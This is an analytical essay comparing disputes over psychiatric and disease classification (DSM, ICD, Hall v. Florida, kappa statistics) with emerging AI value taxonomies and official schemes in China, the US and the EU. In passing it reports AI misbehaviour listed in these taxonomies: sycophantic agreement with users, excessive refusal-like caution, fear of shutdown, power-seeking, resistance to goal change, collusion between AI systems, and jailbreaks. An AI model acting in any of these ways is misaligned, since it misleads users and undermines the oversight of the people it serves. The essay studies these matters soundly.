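# What disputes over psychiatric and disease classification predict for official taxonomies of AI values

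## What the medical manuals and the AI value taxonomies are

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) and the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) are the two reference lists doctors use to name mental disorders. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the DSM. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the ICD, which also covers all other diseases and causes of death. Both began as tools for counting. Policy-makers, criminal courts and insurers now consult the DSM, as Kawa and Giordano (2012) note in *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, and hospitals put ICD codes on their bills.

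Researchers and AI companies have recently begun to draw up similar lists for AI systems. An AI value taxonomy is an organised list of the values, such as honesty, deference or neutrality, that a system's answers express. Governments are starting to write such lists into standards and contracts. An official scheme is a taxonomy that a government, regulator or standards body uses to grant or refuse money, market access or legal standing. Medicine has long experience of lists that were first used to describe cases and later used to decide them, and the disputes that followed are the closest precedent for the AI schemes.

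### Two lists made for counting

Death certificates are older than any common list of diseases. In fifteenth-century northern Italy, city health boards that feared plague withheld burial papers until someone had filed the dead person's name, age and cause of death, according to *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011). England passed a registration law in 1837 that provided for inquiry into causes of death, and from 1839 William Farr compiled the returns into statistics. Comparing countries' statistics required a shared list of causes. The Pan American Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision* (1995) traces the ICD to a list of 161 entries that Jacques Bertillon produced in 1893. WHO took over with the Sixth Revision in 1948, the first to include nonfatal illnesses.

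Moriyama and colleagues describe cause-of-death statistics as "mainly by-products of a legal process". The law supplied the data, but the resulting table was not used to make decisions about individuals until later, with hospital record-keeping and billing.

The US Census Bureau wanted to know how common mental illness was, and in 1918 the APA, then under an older name, produced the DSM's predecessor, the *Statistical Manual for the Use of Institutions for the Insane*. Kawa and Giordano count 22 categories in it. Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, count 21, of which 19 were psychotic disorders, and add that American psychiatrists largely ignored the book through ten editions. One reason, according to Grob's *Origins of DSM-I*, is that before the First World War psychiatrists cared about diagnosis but had no interest in systematic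 classification, and the first official list was made to meet a need for hospital data.

By the 1950s the United States had five official classification systems, one each for the asylums, the Army, the Navy, the Veterans Administration and the prisons. The APA sent a draft of a single replacement to 520 psychiatrists, got 241 replies, and published the first DSM in 1952. Surís and colleagues explain that because the manual existed to generate population figures, it did not let a doctor give one patient two diagnoses. DSM-II dropped that rule in 1968. Michael First, a psychiatrist who helped edit several later editions, says in *Efforts to Describe Mental Illnesses Continue to Make Progress* (2019), an article in the APA's newspaper, Psychiatric News, that the first two editions "had little impact on the mental health fields".

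### From descriptions to checklists

The early definitions were short and overlapped. DSM-I also used terms such as "depressive reaction" and "schizophrenic reaction", which reflected the psychoanalytic assumption that the illness was a response to stress. Around 1970, a research team investigated why New York hospitals recorded so much more schizophrenia and so much less manic depression than London hospitals. The team interviewed patients, rated videotapes and reviewed case records, and found that the discrepancy came largely from differences in how doctors diagnosed patients. Many New Yorkers diagnosed with schizophrenia would have been diagnosed with manic-depressive illness in London. Meanwhile, insurers were growing reluctant to pay for conditions that seemed poorly defined.

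In 1972, John Feighner and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, who had been working on a remedy, published explicit research criteria for 16 disorders. Robert Spitzer, whom the APA chose to run the next revision, expanded the criteria and put them into one format. In DSM-III, which appeared in 1980, diagnosis became close to a count. The psychiatrist checks whether the patient has at least a given number of listed symptoms, whether they have lasted a minimum time, and whether any excluding condition applies. The manual mostly left out causes. The APA had planned to match the manual to the ICD's ninth revision, but the psychiatric criteria in that revision then changed to match DSM-III.

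This report uses two terms from that period, reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same case the same label. Validity is the degree to which the label identifies what it is supposed to identify. A label can be highly reliable without being valid. For example, ten people given a birth date of 5 May and a table of the zodiac will all answer Taurus, but the label's validity depends on whether people born in early May really are more stubborn than everyone else. Testing that requires evidence from outside the label, which in medicine includes family studies, laboratory findings and the later course of the illness.

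DSM-III was meant to be both reliable and valid. Surís and colleagues credit it with both, which is generous because, according to Kawa and Giordano, the field trials that ran from September 1977 to September 1979 were meant to assess reliability, or whether raters agreed.

### How Anthropic sorted Claude's values

People ask chatbots many questions that have no purely factual answer. When a parent asks how to look after a new baby, for example, the reply may stress caution or convenience. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives this example in its plain-language summary, *Values in the wild*. The research paper of the same name (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is the first large attempt to list the values in such replies from real use. The list has no official standing, but the method deserves a close look because an official list of AI values would need a similar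 one.

The team drew 700,000 conversations at random from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, all from 18 to 25 February 2025. About 91% were with one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results describe the AI of early 2025. A smaller model then rated each conversation from one to four by how much judgement it called for. A question about the capital of France would be level one, and "Should I become a vegetarian?" would be level four. The team kept levels three and four, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%. Level three includes questions about software design, so plenty of ordinary technical work stayed in.

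Claude 3.5 Sonnet next read each remaining conversation and named the values in the AI's messages, using one to four words for each. No human read the conversations. A value meant any normative consideration that appears to influence the response, and the prompt told the model to include values that the AI showed through its choices and framing, as well as those it stated. The number of values this method finds depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In an appendix example from a public collection of chat logs, a user asked for shorter product titles for plastic chillies and a fake dessert, and the chatbot supplied them. The extractor returned "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". A stricter prompt, which counted only values that the AI stated outright, returned "none" for the same chat. The broader prompt found four values per conversation on average and found none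 in only 1.4% of cases.

Six people checked the extractor's work on 80 conversations that users had sent in as feedback, and accepted its list of AI values 98.8% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the reviewers saw the extractor's answer and reasoning when they judged whether it covered what they would have said themselves. No two people labeled the same conversation separately so that their results could be compared, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation.

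The extraction produced 3,307 distinct values. The team converted each label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings had similar numbers, and grouped similar labels using k-means clustering. A language model proposed names for the groups, merged duplicates and assigned each value to a parent. People then reviewed every group and rewrote names that seemed unclear or wrong. Repeating this procedure reduced the 3,307 values to 266 groups, then 26, then five. Practical values, such as efficiency and quality, made up 31.4% of all value expressions, followed by epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%).

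The team chose five top groups and four levels before the run. A formula then set the target number of groups at each level to (5/3,307)^(1/3), or about 11.5%, of the number at the level below. That gives roughly 380 and 44 for the two middle levels, and the actual figures are lower, presumably because the model merged duplicates. If the team had asked for eight top groups, it would have got about eight from the same conversations. The abstract calls the method "bottom-up", which describes the labels at the base more accurately than the headings at the top.

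Huang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They infer values from patterns in the responses and make no claim about anything intrinsic to the model. If Claude writes a prayer because a user wants one, the extractor may record "religious devotion", and the reviewers found it debatable whether that value was Claude's. Claude also labelled its own responses, which may bias the results towards "helpful". In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges where a user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether this was appropriate responsiveness or flattery. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" also appeared. Anthropic thinks these most likely came from jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's guardrails, in which case they reflect the user as much as the model.

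The most awkward limit for regulators is that they cannot use the method to vet a model before release, because it needs many real conversations.

### Manuals of machine disorders

Other researchers have openly modelled their work on the medical manuals. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed modelling harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder. They wanted "human- and machine-readable catalogs" of these disorders as counterparts to the DSM-5 (2013). Several such catalogs now exist.

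*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) lists 32 dysfunctions on seven axes, from failures of knowing to failures of valuing. Each has diagnostic criteria, a presumed cause, a human analogue and suggested remedies. Synthetic Confabulation means making things up, and Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome means moral caution so excessive that a model stops being useful. The two authors call the framework "analogical, not literal" and do not claim that machines suffer. They built it from the research literature and published incidents, then tested it with 12 professional colleagues, who read 20 short case descriptions and chose one of three diagnoses for each. The average rater chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. One pair of self-described experts reached a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.70.

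Those numbers are respectable, but the test was easy. Each rater's own vote helped decide which answer was the most popular, and several of the case descriptions nearly state the answer. In one, a chatbot was "expressing fear of deletion", and the matching option was "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". Some cases also don't fit the framework's own definition, which covers persistent patterns and excludes simple bugs. One such case is a caching error that briefly showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats.

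*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) starts from the principle that disease can be defined in AI just as it can in humans. Its taxonomy, DSA-1 (the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders, version 1), has 45 disorders in nine chapters, with a code, criteria and treatments for each, and it splits what people loosely call hallucination into several separate conditions. The authors worked from public incident reports and papers, through several drafts with the help of language models, and without any expert consensus. They leave expert panels and tests of whether different people would assign the same code to future work, but they already ask regulators to build this kind of screening into oversight, and suggest that mandatory diagnostic reporting would make audits easier to verify.

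The third project is by Jihoon Jeong, a physician at a South Korean research institute. His *Model Medicine* (2026) outlines a discipline with 15 branches and cites the ICD and DSM as patterns for its classification of disorders. Jeong reports that a tool for scanning model internals works, but he describes the framework for treatment as "entirely theoretical". His *M-CARE* (2026) supplies 20 case reports, each in a 13-part format and sorted into five categories.

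Eight of the 20 cases come from a single AI agent that reported on its own behaviour on a social platform. In one, the agent says that it received 312 instructions in 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous, and never asked what its user meant. This is called Clarification Aversion Syndrome. Eleven more cases rest on partly controlled observation or on published sources, and one is a controlled experiment. No outside group has repeated any of the 20. Jeong calls the categories a working hypothesis, which seems right when so many of the cases come from one agent.

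Jeong's two main borrowings fit poorly with psychiatry's own experience. He assesses every case on four axes, after the multi-axial system of DSM-III. The APA abandoned that system in DSM-5, partly because clinicians used one axis inconsistently and another measured poorly, as Surís and colleagues report. Jeong knows this but argues that a young field needs the forced structure. He also sorts disorders by whether their cause lies in the model's training, its instructions or its context. DSM-III avoided sorting by cause because untested causal theories had made a mess of the earlier editions. Causes may be easier to test in AI, where an experimenter can change one instruction and run the same model again.

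### Values, faults and risks

Some of these lists contain values, some contain faults, and some contain risks. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant. A list of values might record "emotional validation", a label in Anthropic's data, without implying that the response was good or bad. A list of faults would record a defect. In *Psychopathia Machinalis* it would be Parasitic Hyperempathy, where a system puts the user's comfort ahead of the facts. A list of risks would record that the user may lose their savings, and ideally how likely that is and how bad it would be.

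Each kind needs different evidence. Values can, at least in principle, be identified from the answer. Identifying a fault requires a standard of correct behaviour, which somebody has to set. *Psychopathia Machinalis* uses "normative or intended operation", which leaves open whose intention counts. In the controlled experiment in *M-CARE*, a model that cooperated 95% of the time in a game did so only 20% of the time once its instructions told it to compete. Jeong classifies this as pathology, even though whoever wrote the instructions got the behaviour they asked for. Risks depend on facts about the world outside the system, and they include harm from a system that works as intended, for instance when a fraudster uses it to write convincing letters.

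The DSM lists faults and has no entries for good traits such as patience or candour. Psychiatry's experience therefore applies most directly to the catalogues of machine disorders, and less directly to a neutral inventory of values like Anthropic's. This difference disappears once an authority requires a value, because lacking it then counts as a defect that somebody has to diagnose. The official schemes now appearing in China, the United States and the European Union mix values, faults and risks, so the medical comparison will fit some of their clauses much better than others.

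### What an argument from medical history can establish

Two manuals are too small a sample to support a general law of classification, and they are not independent, since the ICD's psychiatric criteria moved to match DSM-III. But we can identify mechanisms in their history by which a list, once people use it for something, changes what they do or becomes hard to change when it no longer suits them. Each mechanism operates only under certain conditions. Before it can support a prediction about AI, someone has to work out what those conditions were in medicine, check whether they also hold around AI systems, and say what observation would count against the prediction.

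DSM-I had a rule against giving a patient two diagnoses. The manual's makers adopted it for the sake of statistics, and it stayed in the book that clinicians had to use until 1968. A choice made for one purpose survives when the list passes to another use. Anthropic's five top-level groups are a similar choice, made to render thousands of labels readable. If an agency took over that taxonomy for an official scheme, the comparison predicts that the five headings would go into the rules without anyone having tested whether a different number sorted models better. This is an inference from the medical case alone, since no agency has done it. The prediction would be false if the agency first re-ran the grouping under other settings and chose the headings based on the results. That is a real possibility, because Anthropic has published the labels and their frequencies, and sorting them again takes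 much less work than re-examining the asylum patients of 1952 would have.

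## How a descriptive list becomes a legal requirement

The DSM and the ICD acquired most of their legal force because other institutions adopted them. The APA and WHO wrote them for counting and treating patients, and the APA printed warnings about the limits of its manual. But insurers, government agencies and courts needed definitions of mental conditions and found no other list of comparable standing. Once a payment or a criminal sentence depended on a label, the people who applied it had much more reason to study the criteria than the warnings.

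The AI lists in China, the United States and the European Union entered the law differently from medical classifications, so only some of the lessons from medical classification apply to them.

### Diagnosis codes and payment

American insurers want a reason for each bill, and a diagnosis code supplies one. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying most hospitals a fixed price for each type of case instead of basing payment on the cost of each stay. It determines the type largely from the ICD codes on the claim. In 2000 the federal health department required electronic insurance claims to use the American version of the ICD for diagnoses. The DSM has no such status, but the APA prints the matching ICD code beside each DSM diagnosis. A psychiatrist who bills for treating depression therefore reports an ICD code, usually chosen using the DSM's criteria.

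US federal rules on insurance for mental illness show how a descriptive list can become a legal requirement. A 2008 law stopped most health plans from covering mental illness on worse terms than physical illness, which raised the question of what counts as a mental illness. Regulations issued in 2013 required plans to define it according to generally recognised standards of medical practice, and gave the DSM and the ICD as examples. Revised regulations in 2024 removed most of that discretion by requiring plans to treat any condition they covered as a mental health condition if it appeared in the DSM or in the ICD's chapter on mental disorders. In May 2025 the government suspended enforcement of the 2024 changes while an employers' group challenged them in court.

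Borrowing the manuals made sense because an outside list prevents insurers from avoiding the parity rules by declaring that an expensive condition is not a mental illness. But nobody had to show that the DSM's diagnostic boundaries were right for deciding whose treatment gets paid for, and the APA had not drawn them for that purpose.

### The warning in the DSM

In a cautionary statement about using the DSM-5 (2013) in court, the APA explains that it developed the manual's definition of mental disorder for clinicians, public health workers and researchers, and that the definition does not meet every technical need of lawyers. A diagnosis does not usually establish that someone meets a legal standard, such as competence to stand trial, because people with the same diagnosis can differ widely in their abilities. The APA also advises against people without clinical training using the manual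 to diagnose anyone.

The APA says in the statement that diagnoses can help judges understand a person's condition and can limit uninformed speculation about mental illness. It objects to treating a diagnosis as the answer to the legal question. The first condition it gives as an example is intellectual disability, and a year later the Supreme Court decided a case about that condition.

### IQ scores and the death penalty

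In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability. Applying the ruling required a definition of intellectual disability, so the Court cited clinicians' definitions and left the states to work out the details. These definitions have three parts: markedly low intellectual functioning, difficulty with the skills of daily life, and onset during childhood.

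Florida's statute has the same structure. It defines low functioning as a score at least two standard deviations below the average on an intelligence test. The average is 100 and a standard deviation is usually 15 points, so the limit is 70. Florida's Supreme Court made this a strict cutoff, so a prisoner who scored 71 could not present any evidence on the rest of the definition. Clinicians instead treat each score as the middle of a range, for example five points either way, because any test is imprecise. They also consider evidence of how the person copes.

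In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Florida's IQ cutoff of 70 was unconstitutional. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds, which left 71 as the lowest. Before Florida introduced the cutoff, another sentencing court had found substantial evidence that Hall had been intellectually disabled all his life.

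Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for the majority, gave doctors less authority than critics of the ruling suggest. He called the legal finding "distinct from a medical diagnosis", though informed by the medical framework, which he found especially helpful because nobody had offered the Court another definition. He also relied on the practice of the states, at most nine of which had a strict cutoff at 70. Florida had adopted the profession's number but left out the profession's account of how imprecise it is. The Court restored that account 12 years after *Atkins*, which shows that a lost caveat can return if someone with authority over the institution that dropped it insists on it.

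Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Eighth Amendment requires courts to apply the standards of society at large, and that the majority had substituted those of "a small professional elite" (quoted in PsychiatryOnline's report of the ruling). *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty* reports that the dissenters objected above all to the majority's deference to the American Psychiatric Association, which had filed a brief in the case. Oyez (2013) summarises Alito's practical objections. He argued that professional bodies often change their standards, so a constitutional rule tied to them would be unstable and keep producing lawsuits. He also argued that Florida already allowed for error in a way, since a prisoner could submit several test scores.

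That last argument is weaker than it looks. Using several scores does reduce the error, but Florida's rule did not combine them in a way that did so. The argument about instability is better, and later cases partly test it.

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a Texas court's finding that Bobby James Moore was not intellectually disabled. The Texas court had used a clinical definition from 1992 and factors that Texas judges had devised. It based its conclusion on Moore's IQ scores, although the range around his adjusted score of 74 extended below 70. The Supreme Court ruled that states need not follow everything in the latest medical guide but may not disregard current medical standards. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, agreed that the Texas factors were unacceptable. But he objected that the majority had confused setting clinical standards,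 which is a job for clinicians, with interpreting the Constitution, which is a job for judges. He also thought the ruling didn't make clear how far states could depart from the manuals, which seems a fair criticism.

The litigation has continued. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should consider several IQ scores together. Joseph Smith, who was convicted of murder in 1998, had five scores from 72 to 78. Alabama suggested using the median, the average, a composite, the overlap of the ranges or the highest score, and conceded that experts had no consensus. In May 2026 the Court dismissed the case without answering the question, which left in place a lower court's finding that Smith is intellectually disabled.

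Alito was right about the lawsuits, but the cause in *Hamm* was different from the one he gave, since the APA had not changed its position. The courts had borrowed a measure from clinicians, who combine scores by judgement, and then needed a legal rule for combining them. I expect the same difficulty with any AI measure that moves from research into law.

### China's 31 risks

None of the three official AI schemes started as a neutral description of how models behave. The Chinese and American governments decided what they wanted from AI systems and then had lists written to get it. The schemes therefore lack the first stage of the medical path, in which a cautious description spreads because nothing else is available, but all three show the second, in which reference material becomes a requirement.

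China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Public AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In February 2024 the national committee on cybersecurity standards published a technical document that described what a safe service should look like and listed 31 risks. The committee developed this into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

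The drafters' stated purpose is safety. They write that generative AI has brought convenience along with many new cybersecurity risks, which makes baselines urgent, and that the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation. Their 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting violence or obscenity |
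| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invasion of privacy; endangering health |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that cannot help the user |

Only the first group is distinctively Chinese, and even that includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which most governments would want to keep out of a chatbot's answers. The list mixes political values, ordinary faults and harms to third parties, and a model's output counts as the same kind of failure whichever of these it contains. The drafters copied the first group closely from the 2023 rules, whereas in medicine the law borrowed from a list that already existed.

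The 31 risks are listed in an appendix labelled "for Reference", but a provider that follows the standard has to use it, because the main text states that providers "shall" ensure that at least 90% of sampled outputs are free of all 31 risks. The standard itself is only recommended, as the letters GB/T indicate, so companies may in principle decline to follow it. It applies to providers, and for the authorities and outside testers it is only a reference. But a company that needs to file has a strong reason to follow the standard, because the drafters wrote it to support filing.

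How strictly officials apply it is less clear. CSET questions in its introduction whether the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. If the medical comparison holds, officials and testers will treat the 31 risks as the complete checklist and reject an equally thorough assessment that is organised differently. This is an inference, and it would be false if providers regularly completed their filings with a different list.

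### Truth-seeking and neutrality in American contracts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two conditions for the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, turned these conditions into purchasing instructions in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

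The first condition is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second is ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them.

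The administration says it wants the government to buy reliable models that the public can trust and that are free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The memo covers government procurement, not private use of AI. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. Vought also allows for context, noting that neutrality will matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

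For now, compliance is mainly paperwork. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may ask for more, including bias test results, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo sets no minimum score for models and lapses after two years unless renewed.

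It does attach a consequence. Agencies "should" identify the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance with a material condition. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that courts must look beyond the government's label to decide whether a condition is material. Most of the DSM's legal consequences came after clinicians had been using its criteria for years, but these requirements were given legal force before anyone had agreed on a way to measure neutrality.

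The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, then wrote a standard clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was the first draft, published in March. GSA revised it in June, and announced the final version at the end of September. The neutrality requirement changed at almost every step:

| Document | What it requires on neutrality | Consequence for the supplier |
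|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | No favouring of "ideological dogmas such as DEI"; no built-in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them | Pays decommissioning costs if the agency terminates for noncompliance |
| Vought's memo, December 2025 | The same, without the mention of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) | Requirements material to payment; possible termination |
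| GSA's draft clause, March 2026 | DEI restored as the example; no exception for judgements that users prompt or can see | Suspension until the problem is fixed; decommissioning costs after termination |
| GSA's final clause, autumn 2026 | No express ban on partisan judgements; the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the order |

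The March draft is the clearest example in AI policy of a text omitting an earlier caveat. It left out the order's exception, which lets a model write a partisan speech for a user who wants one. Without that exception, a supplier could not be sure whether such a speech broke the contract. The draft also extended the principles from LLMs to AI systems in general.

The final clause is much milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will 2026) quotes the new wording. A contractor must now make only "reasonable efforts" to build and set up its model so that it answers factual questions and puts "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first. It "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". GSA made these changes after two rounds of public comment, and the second drew more than 75 submissions. This is evidence against the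 idea that official lists only become stricter. As in *Hall*, someone outside the drafting body objected, but here the objection came before the rule took effect, and GSA removed the whole neutrality duty, which had been missing an exception.

The revised clause reduces contractors' duties more than it reduces the government's powers. Contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists those principles. The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) includes reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and thought they reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of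 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not object to testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though with less scope to do so than before.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It also overrides conflicting terms of service. The executive order and the memo remain in force, so an agency can still write the full neutrality principle into its own contracts.

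The Pentagon has provided the means to do that. On 20 October its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders a memo with templates for documenting the principles, putting them into solicitations and enforcing them in contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to the context and risk of the purchase. A contracting officer with a deadline will usually prefer approved wording to writing something new, so I expect most Pentagon contracts for LLMs to repeat the templates with few changes, though a sample of published solicitations could show otherwise.

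The medical path seems most likely to repeat in full with the undefined phrase in GSA's clause, "unsolicited ideological content." An official who wants to test for such content needs a measure, and the contract does not contain one. Researchers and companies have published several. Anthropic, for example, released a test in November 2025 that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the answers. The company warned that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. Vought's memo mentions tests with paired political prompts as the kind of evidence an agency might request.

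The comparison with *Hall* predicts that agencies will adopt an existing research test of this sort and leave its authors' warnings out of the contract documents. This is again an inference, and it would be wrong if GSA published its own definition and error margins, or if agencies never acted on the phrase. Checking the prediction may take a long time because GSA reserved the right in its March draft to keep its benchmarks secret. If agencies do keep them secret, the first good evidence may come from a supplier that challenges a suspension.

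### The European list of model propensities

The European Union's list comes closest to the DSM in form. It is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission says the code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The chapter containing the list covers only the most capable models, those the Act considers to pose systemic risk.

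An appendix to that chapter lists ten propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways:

- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive
- hallucination, misinformation or obscuring of sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness, meaning disregard for legal duties that would bind a person in a similar position
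- pursuit of goals, harmful resistance to having them changed, or power-seeking
- collusion with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems

A company that signs the code agrees to consider these when it looks for ways its model could cause large-scale harm. It does not promise that the model has none of them, and the code gives no criteria for deciding whether a model has any. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

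The code is voluntary. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. But the duties behind it are compulsory, and the Act lets companies rely on an approved code to show that they meet them until formal European standards exist. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission judged the code adequate in August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ten propensities therefore have an indirect legal effect. A company breaks no rule just because its model has one, but a signatory that ignored one could find it harder to argue that it had looked for risks properly.

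Nearly all the conditions that turned the medical lists into requirements are present here. The Commission's staff will have to judge whether a company's search for risks was good enough, and they have a convenient list that no other list matches in standing. If the medical pattern holds, they will come to use the ten propensities as a checklist, and companies will start to report on each one by name, even those nobody can yet measure well. This prediction will have failed if the Commission's decisions up to the end of 2028 discuss only the four compulsory risks and the Commission accepts assessments that skip several propensities without explanation. That could fairly easily happen, because formal standards may replace the code before the habit forms.

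## Whether two raters give the same label

A supplier whose chatbot fails a government test for "unsolicited ideological content" will want to know whether a second tester would have failed it too. Researchers have asked the same question about psychiatric diagnoses since the 1950s. The answer depends heavily on how the two raters observe the case, and the studies with the highest agreement are often the least like ordinary practice. The high agreement figures that AI companies have published for their own labels have the same weakness.

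### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two raters agree, the obvious measure, can be high even when both are guessing. Suppose two graders read the same conversations and each independently flags a random 5% for flattery. On average, both will flag 0.25% of the conversations (0.05 × 0.05) and both will pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they will agree on 90.5% by chance.

Kappa corrects for this:

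kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two guessers get a kappa of 0. If two real graders who also each flag 5% of conversations agree on 92% of them, their kappa is 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16. Their agreement is less than a sixth of the way from chance to perfect. If they each flagged half of the conversations instead, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 92% would give a kappa of 0.84. Percent agreement therefore means little unless we also know how common the label is.

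Raw agreement can also look worse than it is. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases from a list of 30 disorders. Any two doctors agreed about 55% of the time. That sounds like tossing a coin, but with so many diagnoses to choose from they would have agreed only 13% of the time by chance, so the corrected figure is 0.48. (The team used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for studies in which different raters see different cases. It has the same scale.)

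### What the DSM-5 trials found

The APA tested the draft DSM-5 at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, mostly during 2011. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. The trials enrolled 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of them had two interviews with different clinicians. The second interview came four hours to two weeks after the first, which was long enough for the two judgements to count as independent but short enough that few patients would recover or fall ill in between. The 279 clinicians interviewed in their usual way and had about as much training in the new criteria as any clinician could get after publication.

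*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas for 23 diagnoses, counting two of them separately for adults and children. Eight other diagnoses had too few patients for a precise kappa.

| Rating | Kappa | Diagnoses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.60–0.79 | 5 | Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.67; autism spectrum disorder, 0.69 |
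| Good | 0.40–0.59 | 9 | Schizophrenia, 0.46; alcohol use disorder, 0.40 |
| Questionable | 0.20–0.39 | 6 | Major depression, 0.28; generalised anxiety disorder, 0.20 |
| Unacceptable | Below 0.20 | 3 | Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder in adults, about 0 |

These results are bad because depression and anxiety are among the most common reasons for seeing a psychiatrist. Regier and colleagues think one cause is that many patients had several conditions at once. Suppose one clinician diagnoses a veteran with PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and a drinking problem, and another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three. Graders labeling AI values probably disagree in a similar way. One may list four values in an answer, while another may put them all under "helpfulness".

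The results also varied a lot between sites. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas in San Antonio, with a pooled figure of 0.56. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at Mayo and 0.18 at UCLA. For disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new childhood diagnosis, kappa was 0.49 at a site where most patients were in hospital, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites that mainly saw outpatients. Regier and colleagues suggest that clinicians recognise this disorder more reliably when it is severe. Kappa measures how consistently particular people applied a label to particular cases, so an agency that borrows the label can't assume it will get the same kappa.

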